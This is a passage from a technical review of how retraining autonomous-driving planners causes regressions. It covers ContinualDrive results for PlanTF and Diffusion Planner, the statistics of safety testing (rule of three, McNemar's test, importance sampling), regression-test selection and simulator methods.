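Q(7, j) − Q(0, j) = [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)] + [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)]

The first part covers everything up to the end of the group's own training, and the second covers everything afterwards. Averaging over the seven groups gives:

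Δ_final = Δ_learned + (6/7) BWT

Δ_learned is the average of the first part. It includes the deployed checkpoint's score, Q(0, j), but backward transfer (BWT) does not, so BWT cannot measure any damage that occurs before a group's own training ends.

Suppose the deployed checkpoint scores 0.60 on merging. Training on earlier groups lowers this to 0.50, training on merging lowers it to 0.45, and later updates bring it back to 0.50. Backward transfer is positive (+0.05), even though the final planner scores 0.10 lower on merging than the deployed checkpoint.

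PlanTF's results show the same problem. The table gives averages over PlanTF's 12 core runs, and a positive change in open-loop error means a smaller error.

| | Deployed to just after learning (Δ_learned) | Just after learning to final (BWT) | Deployed to final (Δ_final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop driving score | −0.130 | −0.007 | −0.135 |
| Open-loop error (m) | +1.09 | −1.23 | +0.04 |

In closed loop, PlanTF had lost 0.130 by the time it finished learning each group, but its backward transfer is close to zero, which makes it seem to have forgotten almost nothing. In open loop, the same checkpoints appear to learn each group and then forget it.

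In the first run of each kind of update, the first update accounted for between 44% and 93% of the closed-loop loss up to the end of each group's training. That update used a scenario type that PlanTF had already trained on before deployment, so unfamiliar scenes are unlikely to be the main cause. The loss was clearest with full fine-tuning, where the first update lowered the score by 0.217. With adapters, the drop was 0.075, small enough to be due to chance in which scenarios were in the panel.

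### Counting regressions and repairs

An average can also hide changes in individual scenarios, so Li and colleagues count them. A scenario that goes from pass to fail is a regression, as defined earlier, and one that goes from fail to pass is a repair. The table gives both counts for the first run of each kind of update, relative to the deployed checkpoint.

| | Driving score, 56 scenarios | Regressions | Repairs | Driving score, 630 scenarios | Passes out of 630 |
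|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF, deployed** | 0.528 | – | – | 0.551 | 384 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 | 4 | 0.310 | 239 |
| Adapters alone | 0.378 | 12 | 4 | 0.434 | 329 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 | 5 | 0.496 | 349 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 | 3 | 0.482 | 348 |
| **Diffusion Planner, deployed** | 0.823 | – | – | 0.851 | 558 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 | 0.538 | 424 |
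| Adapters alone | 0.318 | 28 | 2 | 0.330 | 253 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 | 0.820 | 547 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 | 0.829 | 555 |

Every final version in the table fails at least one scenario that the deployed checkpoint passes, so none would meet the strict rule that a repair must cause no regressions. This includes the two versions that score slightly higher than the deployed checkpoint on the small panel.

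Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the final versions caused 146 regressions and 56 repairs in non-reactive simulation. For Diffusion Planner, the totals were 107 regressions and 23 repairs. A scenario can appear in these totals up to 12 times, once per run.

Backward transfer can stay near zero while many individual results change. It is calculated from 48 scenarios per run, or 576 comparisons across the 12 PlanTF runs. Between the end of training on a group and the end of the run, 116 results went from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass, so about 40% of the results changed while the number of passes rose by only one.

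Intermediate versions broke many more scenarios than the final ones. PlanTF's first run with replay broke 23 of the 32 originally passing scenarios at one or more of the seven checkpoints, but only 9 were failures at the end. The run also repaired 15 of the 24 original failures at least once, but only 5 of these repairs remained at the end.

Which scenarios an update breaks depends partly on chance in training. Final versions that differed only in their random seed had different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios for PlanTF, and on 1 to 8 for Diffusion Planner. With projection, PlanTF's first run differed from the deployed checkpoint on 12 scenarios and from the second run, which used another seed, on 13. Repeating such an update with another seed could well break a different set of scenarios.

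The regressions in a particular checkpoint are still real. Repeating 2,048 simulations of the deployed checkpoints changed none of the results. The seed comparison therefore helps to judge a training method, but an operator has to test the exact weights it plans to release.

### Open-loop approvals that closed-loop tests reject

If an operator released every update whose planned paths were closer on average to human driving than the deployed checkpoint's, they would release 6 of the 12 final PlanTF versions. All six had lower driving scores and pass rates than the deployed checkpoint in both non-reactive and reactive simulation. In non-reactive simulation, each update broke 7 to 12 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed checkpoint passed and fixed 2 to 8 of the 24 that the checkpoint failed.

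The evidence against the six versions varies in strength. Only two had a closed-loop loss large enough to rule out chance in the selection of scenarios. Four of the six versions came from the reverse order, which ends with a scenario type from PlanTF's original training, and the other two were the forward runs with replay. In one of these forward runs, the average error of the initial plans in the panel fell by about 1.5 metres, but the driving score also fell, from 0.528 to 0.454.

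One possible reason is that a distance in metres doesn't measure danger. A plan that runs 5 metres ahead of the human driver on an empty road adds more to the average error than one that strays half a metre sideways into a parked car. An update that improves speed on open roads but steers slightly worse near obstacles could therefore look better in an open-loop test.

An operator using the open-loop rule can also reject an update that improves driving. When PlanTF was trained with adapters alone on its last group, its open-loop error on scenarios from the other groups grew by 1.56 metres. But its driving score on the same 48 scenarios rose by 0.226, and it passed 13 more of them and failed none that it had passed before.

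Open-loop tests still detect large failures. They detected all four collapses of Diffusion Planner, and their ranking of the PlanTF runs roughly matched the closed-loop ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Li and colleagues recommend using open-loop tests to detect a collapse and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release the update.

Closed-loop results also depend on how other vehicles behave. In the reactive tests, these vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead. In 36 of 48 comparisons, an update received the same overall verdict (better, worse or not detectably different) in reactive and non-reactive simulation. But for PlanTF in the reverse order, the best and worst methods swapped places. Projection scored 0.510 and full fine-tuning 0.364 in non-reactive simulation, but 0.442 and 0.506 in reactive simulation. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces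 the rule-driven vehicles with learned ones, which also changes how planners rank.

### The "stationary" group and the order of updates

The group with the largest effect on Diffusion Planner is labelled "stationary in traffic", though only 4% of the group's training samples carry that label. This group comes last in the forward order. With adapters alone, the planner stayed close to the deployed checkpoint through the first six updates, with an average difference of −0.038. The seventh update, on this group, then lowered the driving score by 0.468, and the planner finished at 0.318. With replay, it finished at 0.828.

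The next table shows Diffusion Planner's final driving score when the stationary group comes at different points. The deployed checkpoint scores 0.823. The results with the stationary group in fourth place come from additional runs outside the core 24.

| | Last, first seed | Last, second seed | Fourth | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.698 | 0.679 |
| Adapters alone | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.770 | 0.776 |
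| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.817 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.780 | 0.821 |

Training on the stationary group did about as much damage wherever it came in the sequence of updates. With adapters alone, it raised the average open-loop error on the other six groups by 8.2 metres when it came last, 9.9 when fourth and 9.3 when first. If other updates followed, the next one undid most of the damage, so it was no longer visible in the final scores. Replay therefore appears to improve the final score by about half a point on the 0-to-1 scale when the stationary group comes last, and by almost nothing when it comes first.

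Replay could not prevent the damage when the stationary group came first, because it starts storing samples only after the first group and its memory was still empty. The projection had no earlier groups to protect. The three adapter methods are therefore identical during the first update and produce the same checkpoint. In that update, Diffusion Planner's average open-loop error rose from about 3 metres to 11.

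The first repair to a deployed policy carries the same risk, unless the operator fills the memory beforehand with examples from the original training data or from drives the deployed checkpoint handled well. None of the ContinualDrive runs tests this.

The stationary group's size explains only part of the damage. Li and colleagues repeated the forward order with 10,000 samples from every group instead of up to 100,000. The stationary update still raised the error on the other groups by 3.9 metres, about seven times as much as the next most damaging update in that run.

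The training recipe may also have contributed to the collapse. The published Diffusion Planner uses a running average of its weights during training, which smooths out sudden changes, but the updates used the latest weights. The researchers did not test updates with averaging. They note that the recipe did not cause a collapse on any other group.

Freezing the original weights did not protect the planner from this update. Adapters alone caused 1.75 to 2.02 times as much damage to the other groups as full fine-tuning. LoRA caused less damage than the adapters, but in the forward order the planner still finished at only 0.527, or 0.762 with replay.

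Replay also failed to fully preserve performance on high-speed driving, the group left out of training. After the first run with replay, Diffusion Planner still passed all eight high-speed scenarios, but its average score on them fell from 0.984 to 0.934. Its open-loop error on high-speed samples rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, although its error on the groups in memory had hardly grown since it learned them. With adapters alone, it passed only one of the eight scenarios. Engineers can detect this kind of loss by keeping one scenario type out of both the updates and the memory.

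### Final scores, averages and worst checkpoints

The position of the stationary group matters less if engineers look at every checkpoint. When it came fourth, the final open-loop error was about 3.7 metres both with and without replay, but the worst error at an earlier checkpoint was 4.1 metres with replay and 12.6 without.

Averaging over all the checkpoints can reverse the comparison at the final one. In the first forward run of Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning finished 0.220 above adapters alone. Averaged over the seven checkpoints, it was 0.054 below them, because full fine-tuning declined gradually while the adapters did well until the last update.

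For PlanTF, the final version with replay scored 0.076 higher than the one with adapters alone, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.033 to +0.186). Averaging over seven checkpoints gave a similar lead of 0.068, with a narrower interval that excluded zero (+0.022 to +0.114).

The right summary depends on which versions the operator releases. The last version's score matters most if only that version goes into vehicles, since an unreleased version harms nobody, even if its score collapses. If every version goes into service, the worst score matters more. For example, PlanTF with adapters alone finished its first run at 0.378 but had scored 0.198 one update earlier.

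The order of the groups also affected the ranking of the methods far more than the random seed did. Li and colleagues measured the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Averaged over nine open-loop and closed-loop measures, the agreement between rankings from the two seeds was 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner. Between the forward and reverse orders, it was only 0.41 and −0.03. Of 83 comparisons in which one method might be expected to beat another, only 9 met the researchers' test for holding across both seeds and both orders. Researchers who test a single order can therefore end up recommending a method whose advantage comes mainly from the position of one group.

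### No measurable gain over the deployed checkpoint

For their main result, Li and colleagues compared the final version from each of the 24 core runs with the deployed checkpoint on driving score and pass rate, in both kinds of simulation. None of the 96 differences had a 95% interval entirely above zero. All 48 estimates for PlanTF were negative. Diffusion Planner had ten positive estimates, all from runs with replay or projection.

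The small panel could have missed modest improvements. With 56 scenarios, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in driving score only if the change is at least about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. Detecting a gain of 0.05 with the same reliability would require about 90 scenarios per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner, instead of the 8 used.

The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, not for variation between training runs, so they are too narrow to describe what a method would usually achieve.

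All eight final versions tested on the larger panel scored below the deployed checkpoint, including the two that had scored slightly above it on the small panel, so a hidden gain is less likely. Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.820, against 0.851 for the deployed checkpoint. Li and colleagues give no interval for this difference, but the margin of error for the same comparison on the small panel was about 0.05. With 630 scenarios that vary as much, it would shrink to about 0.016, so the loss of 0.031 is probably real. The true margin would be somewhat wider because scenarios from the same recording tend to resemble each other.

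The larger panel still comes from the same pool of recordings that the researchers had used while designing the benchmark, so it is not an independent test.

Training on the groups one after another caused much of the loss, but it does not explain the lack of improvement. The researchers also trained each planner on all seven groups mixed together, with the same number of passes through the data. With mixed training, PlanTF with full fine-tuning finished at 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters alone finished at 0.822 instead of 0.318. None of the four mixed runs exceeded its deployed checkpoint.

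A few of the additional LoRA runs finished above the deployed checkpoint by at most 0.022 in non-reactive driving score. The panel is too small to distinguish a gain of that size from zero.

These results apply only to updates that train a planner on new recordings of human driving. The researchers did not select the recordings to cover situations where the deployed checkpoint had failed, and the recordings contain no corrective targets for the positions in which PlanTF got into trouble. ContinualDrive is therefore good evidence that training on more human driving can make a planner worse, but it does not test whether engineers can repair an observed failure.

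### Why R²LPL's gains were so much larger

Gong and colleagues used the same family of benchmarks and reported large gains in every test. After five rounds of R²LPL, the non-reactive score rose by 22.8 points out of 100 on Test14-hard, 15.9 on Val14 and 21.5 on Test14-random, a set of 261 ordinary scenarios. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

| | ContinualDrive | R²LPL |
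|---|---|---|
| Training targets | Human driving from new recordings | Paths chosen to correct the planner's own mistakes |
| Training and test scenarios | From different recordings | The same |
| Visits to each scenario type | One period of training | A new rollout in every round |
| Starting driving score (out of 100) | 52.8 and 82.3 | 60.7 to 75.4 |

The best evidence concerns the training targets. In Gong and colleagues' own comparison, training on human recordings of the test scenarios barely helped, while one round of corrections raised the score by 11 points. The starting policy and test scenarios were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. ContinualDrive also found no benefit from further training on human recordings.

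R²LPL's corrections also came partly from rules that resemble the benchmark's score. The ContinualDrive updates used each planner's original training objective, which mainly rewards predicting human paths. The PlanTF results show that a planner can get closer to those paths and still drive worse.

A weak starting policy leaves more failures to fix. R²LPL's smallest gain was on Val14, where its planner started highest, at 75.4. Diffusion Planner started at 82.3 on its own panel and had less room to improve. But PlanTF started at 52.8, failed 24 of 56 scenarios and still got worse, so a low starting score does not guarantee improvement. The two studies used different scenarios, so small differences between their scores mean little.

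The overlap between R²LPL's training and test scenarios probably also explains some of its gain. ContinualDrive measures whether a planner drives better in recordings it has never trained on, which is a harder test.

Revisiting scenarios may also matter. R²LPL drives all the scenarios again in each round, so it can detect a failure introduced in one round and train on a correction in the next. In ContinualDrive, a planner that loses a skill in the fifth update never returns to that skill's group. Its replay memory holds old human recordings but no corrections for the new failure.

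A direct comparison could distinguish between these explanations. Engineers could take R²LPL's starting planner and divide a set of scenarios in two, keeping all scenes from the same recording together. They would train one copy on corrections from the first half and another on human driving from that half, then count repairs and regressions on both halves. If the corrected copy outperformed the other only on the first half, the overlap between training and test scenarios would explain most of R²LPL's advantage. If it also did better on the second half, the corrective targets would explain much of the advantage.

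## How many tests a repair needs

An updated policy can pass every test and still fail in situations the tests did not include. Passing every test does limit how common such regressions can be, and the limit depends on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Let p be the regression rate, the chance that a randomly chosen stretch of everyday driving turns out to be a regression. If engineers test n independent scenarios, the chance of seeing no regression at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, they look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

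(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The table applies it to 20-second scenarios.

| Regression rate to exclude | Clean scenarios needed | Simulated driving | Regressions a week in a large fleet at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 17 hours | 29,000 |
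| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 170 hours | 2,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 17,000 hours | 29 |

The last column assumes a fleet that averages 25 miles per hour and drives 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo reported in March 2026. That is about 29 million 20-second stretches a week. Many of the regressions might be minor, such as a needless hesitation, but 3,000 scenarios without a regression are weak evidence for a fleet of this size.

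A single regression in the tests raises the upper bound on the regression rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 scenarios. Retraining the policy to remove that regression changes its weights, so the engineers would have to start the count again from zero.

### Drawing scenarios as the road would

The rule of three assumes that the scenarios are independent and appear in the test as often as they do on the road. Thirty clips from one junction on one afternoon are not independent. Most test sets also contain a much higher proportion of difficult scenes than ordinary traffic does, because engineers choose scenes that are likely to reveal failures.

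Suppose merges make up 5% of driving but half of a test set, and an update breaks 2% of merges and 0.1% of everything else. The regression rate is then 1.05% on the test set but about 0.2% on the road (0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%). Engineers can correct for this by weighting each group's rate by its share of real driving, if they know the shares and sample fairly within each group.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that covering every category of scenario does not by itself give a failure rate. They also question whether searching for difficult scenes always improves safety more than random testing. An early study of large IBM software systems found that over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults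 may improve the vehicle less than repairing a few that cause failures often. The number of repaired scenarios therefore needs the same weighting as the number of regressions.

### Fleet miles and the fatality rate

The best-known calculation of this kind is in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which estimates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the vehicles' own fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it would require observing some 96 deaths.

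Robotaxis have now driven about the first of these distances. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the required distance would be 272 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

Those miles do not meet RAND's condition, however, because they include at least one fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road, was struck by another car and died. RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. With exactly one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. The national rate includes rural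 roads and freeways, while Waymo's safety comparison covers surface streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark.

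### Why a new version cannot inherit the old miles

Waymo changed its software while accumulating those miles, so they do not measure the safety of any single version. A version that ran on the whole fleet at 4 million miles a week would need about 68 weeks to drive 272 million miles. If an update raised the injury-crash rate by half, from 0.67 to about 1.0 per million miles, the operator would need about 43 million miles, or 11 weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

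Miles driven with the old version are still relevant if the new version resembles it, but how much they count depends on how sure the operator is that the update made nothing worse. Suppose the operator is 90% sure of this and allows a 10% chance that the update introduced a failure in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios. More miles with the old version cannot reduce that 10%. If failures are otherwise negligible, the new version must complete about 2,400 scenarios without failing to raise the operator's confidence to 99%.

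Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate the value of old evidence by setting a few constraints and taking the least favourable case that satisfies them, so they don't have to assume an exact probability for every possible failure rate. In their example, a vehicle that has driven safely in winter has to drive in summer. The assessors are 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Winter scenarios beyond those 1,000 add almost nothing.

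The example changes the season but not the software, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. An earlier paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), applies similar reasoning to new versions of a vehicle, using what is known about how the old and new failure rates are related. For a retrained policy, the tests have to establish that relationship. In ContinualDrive, none of the 24 final versions measurably improved on its deployed checkpoint, so it would be hard to justify starting with 90% confidence that an update had made nothing worse.

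### Comparing two policies on the same scenarios

Engineers can learn more from each test by running the deployed checkpoint and the updated policy on the same scenarios. Some scenarios are much harder than others, so if the policies were tested on different samples, one might do better only because its sample was easier. Pairing the tests removes that source of error. If the simulator has random elements, engineers should use the same random draws for both policies where possible.

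The standard test for paired pass-or-fail results is McNemar's. It ignores scenarios that both policies pass or both fail, since these do not show which policy is better. If the update made no overall difference, each remaining scenario would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression.

Suppose an update produces 12 repairs and 4 regressions. The chance of 4 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is:

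(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536 = 0.038

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads. An equally uneven result in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this probability, or about 0.077. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the net gain of 8 scenarios is not statistically significant.

The same net gain can be much stronger evidence if fewer results changed. With 8 repairs and no regressions, p is about 0.008. If the sample were twice as large and the original 12 repairs and 4 regressions became 24 and 8, p would be about 0.007.

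Pairing also strengthens the evidence in the earlier example, where a patch fixed 30 scenarios and broke 10, raising the number of passes from 950 to 970 out of 1,000. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002. If the same pass rates came from two separate samples of 1,000 scenarios, the p-value would be about 0.02.

Tests on small panels often can't establish whether an update made a policy worse, as ContinualDrive's power figures also showed. In the first run of full fine-tuning, PlanTF had 19 regressions and 4 repairs (p = 0.003), so the update clearly made it worse. With projection, it had 9 regressions and 3 repairs (p = 0.15), so the result is inconclusive.

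McNemar's test compares the number of repairs with the number of regressions, so an update that improves the policy significantly can still cause too many regressions. For example, an update with 200 repairs and 50 regressions passes easily. An operator therefore also needs a limit on the regression rate itself. If 4 regressions appear in 1,000 representative scenarios, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 9 in 1,000.

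### Making rare events common in a test

Random testing spends most of its time on uneventful driving. Adversarial search instead looks for situations that make the policy fail. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest the tested one and rewarded it for each crash. In one crash, three vehicles boxed in the tested car. Such a search can give engineers useful failures to repair, but it cannot show how often those failures would occur on the road. A search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate either, because it may have missed situations in which the policy fails.

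Importance sampling also makes dangerous events more frequent, but then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. After n tests, the estimated crash rate is:

Crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all tests that end in a crash

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios on the road, and the policy crashes in 10% of cut-ins and nowhere else, so its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 3 million random tests. If half the tests contain a cut-in, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and about 570 tests give the same precision.

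Feng and colleagues automated the choice of dangerous events. In their system, surrounding vehicles behave normally most of the time but sometimes make a hostile manoeuvre, with a probability learned by a neural network. They trained the network only on safety-critical moments, because the rest of the data contained little information about crashes. In the main experiment, they discarded more than 99% of time steps. The next table shows how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

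| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track with virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track with virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

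The reductions are in the number of test runs and exclude the simulation needed to train the hostile traffic. The method also failed in one variant, where the network learned from tests generated by its own current choices and the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate.

Later work has tried to improve both the sampling and the traffic model it uses. In an experiment in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the error of the importance-sampling estimate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tests, while the error with ordinary sampling fell in proportion to 1/√n. Making the estimate 10 times as precise would therefore take about 10 times as many tests with importance sampling and 100 times as many without it.

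*Sim2Val* (2025) instead combines results from test platforms whose outcomes are correlated, such as real drives and simulations of the same scenes. If the correlation is 0.9 and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance of the estimate can fall by as much as 81%, so about a fifth of the real tests could then give the same precision. The method assumes that all samples come from the distribution of interest, but engineers often collect the most interesting scenes. The correlation may also change when the policy does.

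All these estimates depend on P(x). If the dangerous cut-in happens twice as often as the engineers assume, the estimated crash rate is half the true one, however many tests they run. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a traffic model based on the normal distribution significantly underestimated crash rates. A model based on a power law, which makes extreme actions less rare, matched real-world data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts the frequency of human errors in simulated traffic to match crash statistics. It assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes, which may not hold when several errors combine.

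### Accelerated tests after the policy changes

A test designed around the old policy's failures can miss those of the new one. In the cut-in example, suppose a repair reduces crashes in cut-ins from 10% to 1% but introduces a crash in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary scenarios. The true crash rate rises from 10 to 11 per million scenarios. If the engineers repeat their 570 accelerated tests, half of them with cut-ins, they will probably see about three cut-in crashes and estimate a rate of about 1 per million, which looks like a tenfold improvement.

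The new type of crash has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the 285 ordinary tests. If it does appear, it gets a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 3,500 per million. The estimate is correct on average, but nearly every experiment gives one that is far too low. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because it is based on the variation among crashes the engineers saw.

The estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero wherever a crash is possible. If engineers drop a type of scenario because the old policy always handled it, they violate this condition if the new policy fails there. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in traffic trained for the first and still obtained an accurate estimate with about a thousandth of the usual number of tests. This is encouraging, but testing one other model doesn't establish that the method will detect a new kind of failure.

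Engineers can guard against this by adding a random sample of ordinary driving to the accelerated tests. In the example, ruling out new failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary scenarios without a failure. That is more than 500 times the 570 accelerated tests, but a tenth of the 3 million random tests that the accelerated tests replaced.

### Computing costs

The computing time a simulation needs depends on how much of the vehicle and its surroundings the software has to model. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, ran 224 tests of a driver-assistance system in Simulink, a widely used engineering simulator. They report a total of 59 hours, or about 16 minutes per test, but their separate times for the cruise-control and lane-keeping tests add up to only 24 hours, or about 6.5 minutes per test. At these rates,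 3,000 tests would take 330 to 790 hours on one machine, and 3 million would take 37 to 90 years. Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

Published costs for camera-level simulation are scarce. Da Col and colleagues measured the share of training time spent on rendering and driving, which does not give a cost per test. A rough calculation can still show how the cost grows. For illustration, we can assume that one graphics processor (GPU) needs two hours to simulate one hour of driving with camera images, and that it costs $2 an hour to rent.

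| Target | Simulated driving | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude a regression rate of 1 in 1,000 | 17 hours | 33 hours | $67 |
| Exclude a regression rate of 1 in 1 million | 17,000 hours | 33,000 hours | $67,000 |
| Match the 272 million miles for the fatality rate | 11 million hours | 22 million hours | $44 million |

On these assumptions, an operator could afford to rule out a rate of 1 in a million before a release, but probably not for every candidate checkpoint during development. A paired comparison doubles the cost the first time, but after that the operator can reuse the deployed checkpoint's results if the simulator is deterministic and has not changed.

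### Choosing which tests to rerun

In conventional software, engineers often don't need to rerun every test after a change. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes the classic approach, in which a program traces how control and data flow through the source code and selects every test that an edit could affect. If an edit changes only the parking code, for instance, and no motorway test runs that code, the motorway results cannot change.

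Retraining a neural network produces no such list and may not change the source code at all. The network uses most of its weights for every scene, so full fine-tuning can affect any test, as can an adapter that every input passes through.

For some planners, engineers can still identify runs that an update leaves unchanged. If the planner chooses from a fixed library of paths, as in R²LPL, they could feed the updated version every input from a stored run and check whether it chooses the same path each time. If it does, and both the planner and the simulator are deterministic, they can skip that run, just as they can when a corrector's switch never fires. The check requires no new rendering. It is less useful for a planner with continuous outputs, because an update changes almost every output slightly, and small differences can grow during a drive.

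Other methods predict which tests are most likely to fail. The review *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes choosing tests based on a model's uncertainty and on records of earlier tests. CRISP, a method by Bombarda and colleagues, uses safety margins. Before an update, it records how close each test came to breaking a requirement, such as staying at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead. After the update, it runs the tests with the smallest margins first.

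CRISP can also skip some tests to save time. The test set covers seven vehicle models in each driving scenario. If their margins in a scenario are similar, CRISP tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to the other six. The table shows results for the most aggressive setting, which tests one vehicle per scenario.

| Update | Tests that fail after the update | Failing tests missed | Time saved |
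|---|---|---|---|
| Braking limited to 10% of full force | 46 of 133 | 15% | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 4% | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Steering limited to 10% | 33 of 91 | 18% | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Controller plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 68% | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Road-curvature signal reduced to a tenth | 7 of 91 | 0% | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |

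For the shorter planning horizon, CRISP saved less than a third of the time and missed about 17 of the 25 failing tests. Ranking the tests without skipping any is safer because every test eventually runs, but it does not always find the first failure sooner than random ordering. After the change to following distance, CRISP needed nine tests to find a failure, while random ordering needed about three on average.

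Bombarda and colleagues expect CRISP to work when the old margins still indicate which tests are most critical. All five updates changed conventional controllers, and most of them deliberately weakened the system. Retraining a neural network could make it fail a scenario that the old policy passed by a wide margin, and CRISP would rank that scenario near the bottom.

An operator can limit this risk by also running a random sample of the tests it would otherwise skip. Suppose a selection method picks 2,000 tests out of 10,000. If 300 tests chosen at random from the other 8,000 show no regressions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the regression rate in that group, so as many as 80 of the 8,000 could still show regressions.

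## What a simulator can show about a repair

Running more simulated tests reduces errors due to chance, but not errors in the simulator. If every simulated driver brakes in time for a vehicle that cuts in, a policy can cut in dangerously in 3 million tests without a collision. The value of a simulated test therefore depends on which parts of the scene come from a recording and which parts the software generates.

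### What each kind of simulator computes

A driving simulator has to move the other road users and, if the policy uses cameras or lidar, produce what those sensors would record. Many simulators combine several of these methods:

| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Characteristic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded tracks and a map | The recorded positions of other road users | Others ignore the tested vehicle and may drive into it |
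| Rule-driven road users | Starting positions, lanes and a driving rule | New positions at every step | Rigid, uniform behaviour |
| Learned road users | Recent motion and a map | New positions from a model trained on real traffic | Small errors build up, and vehicles may leave the road or collide |
| Reconstructed camera scenes | Recorded images, lidar and object positions | Images from new camera positions | Blur, ghosting and gaps away from the recorded path |
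| Generative world models | A first image, a map, object positions, a text description and recent frames | New video, sometimes with lidar | Invented detail, and quality that declines during a run |

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, describes both log replay and rule-driven vehicles. The rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which computes each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead:

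Acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its desired speed, a its maximum acceleration and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap, s*, grows with speed and with how fast the actual gap is closing. The formula has no term for a vehicle alongside, so a simulated driver doesn't slow down for a car edging into its lane until the software counts that car as the vehicle ahead.

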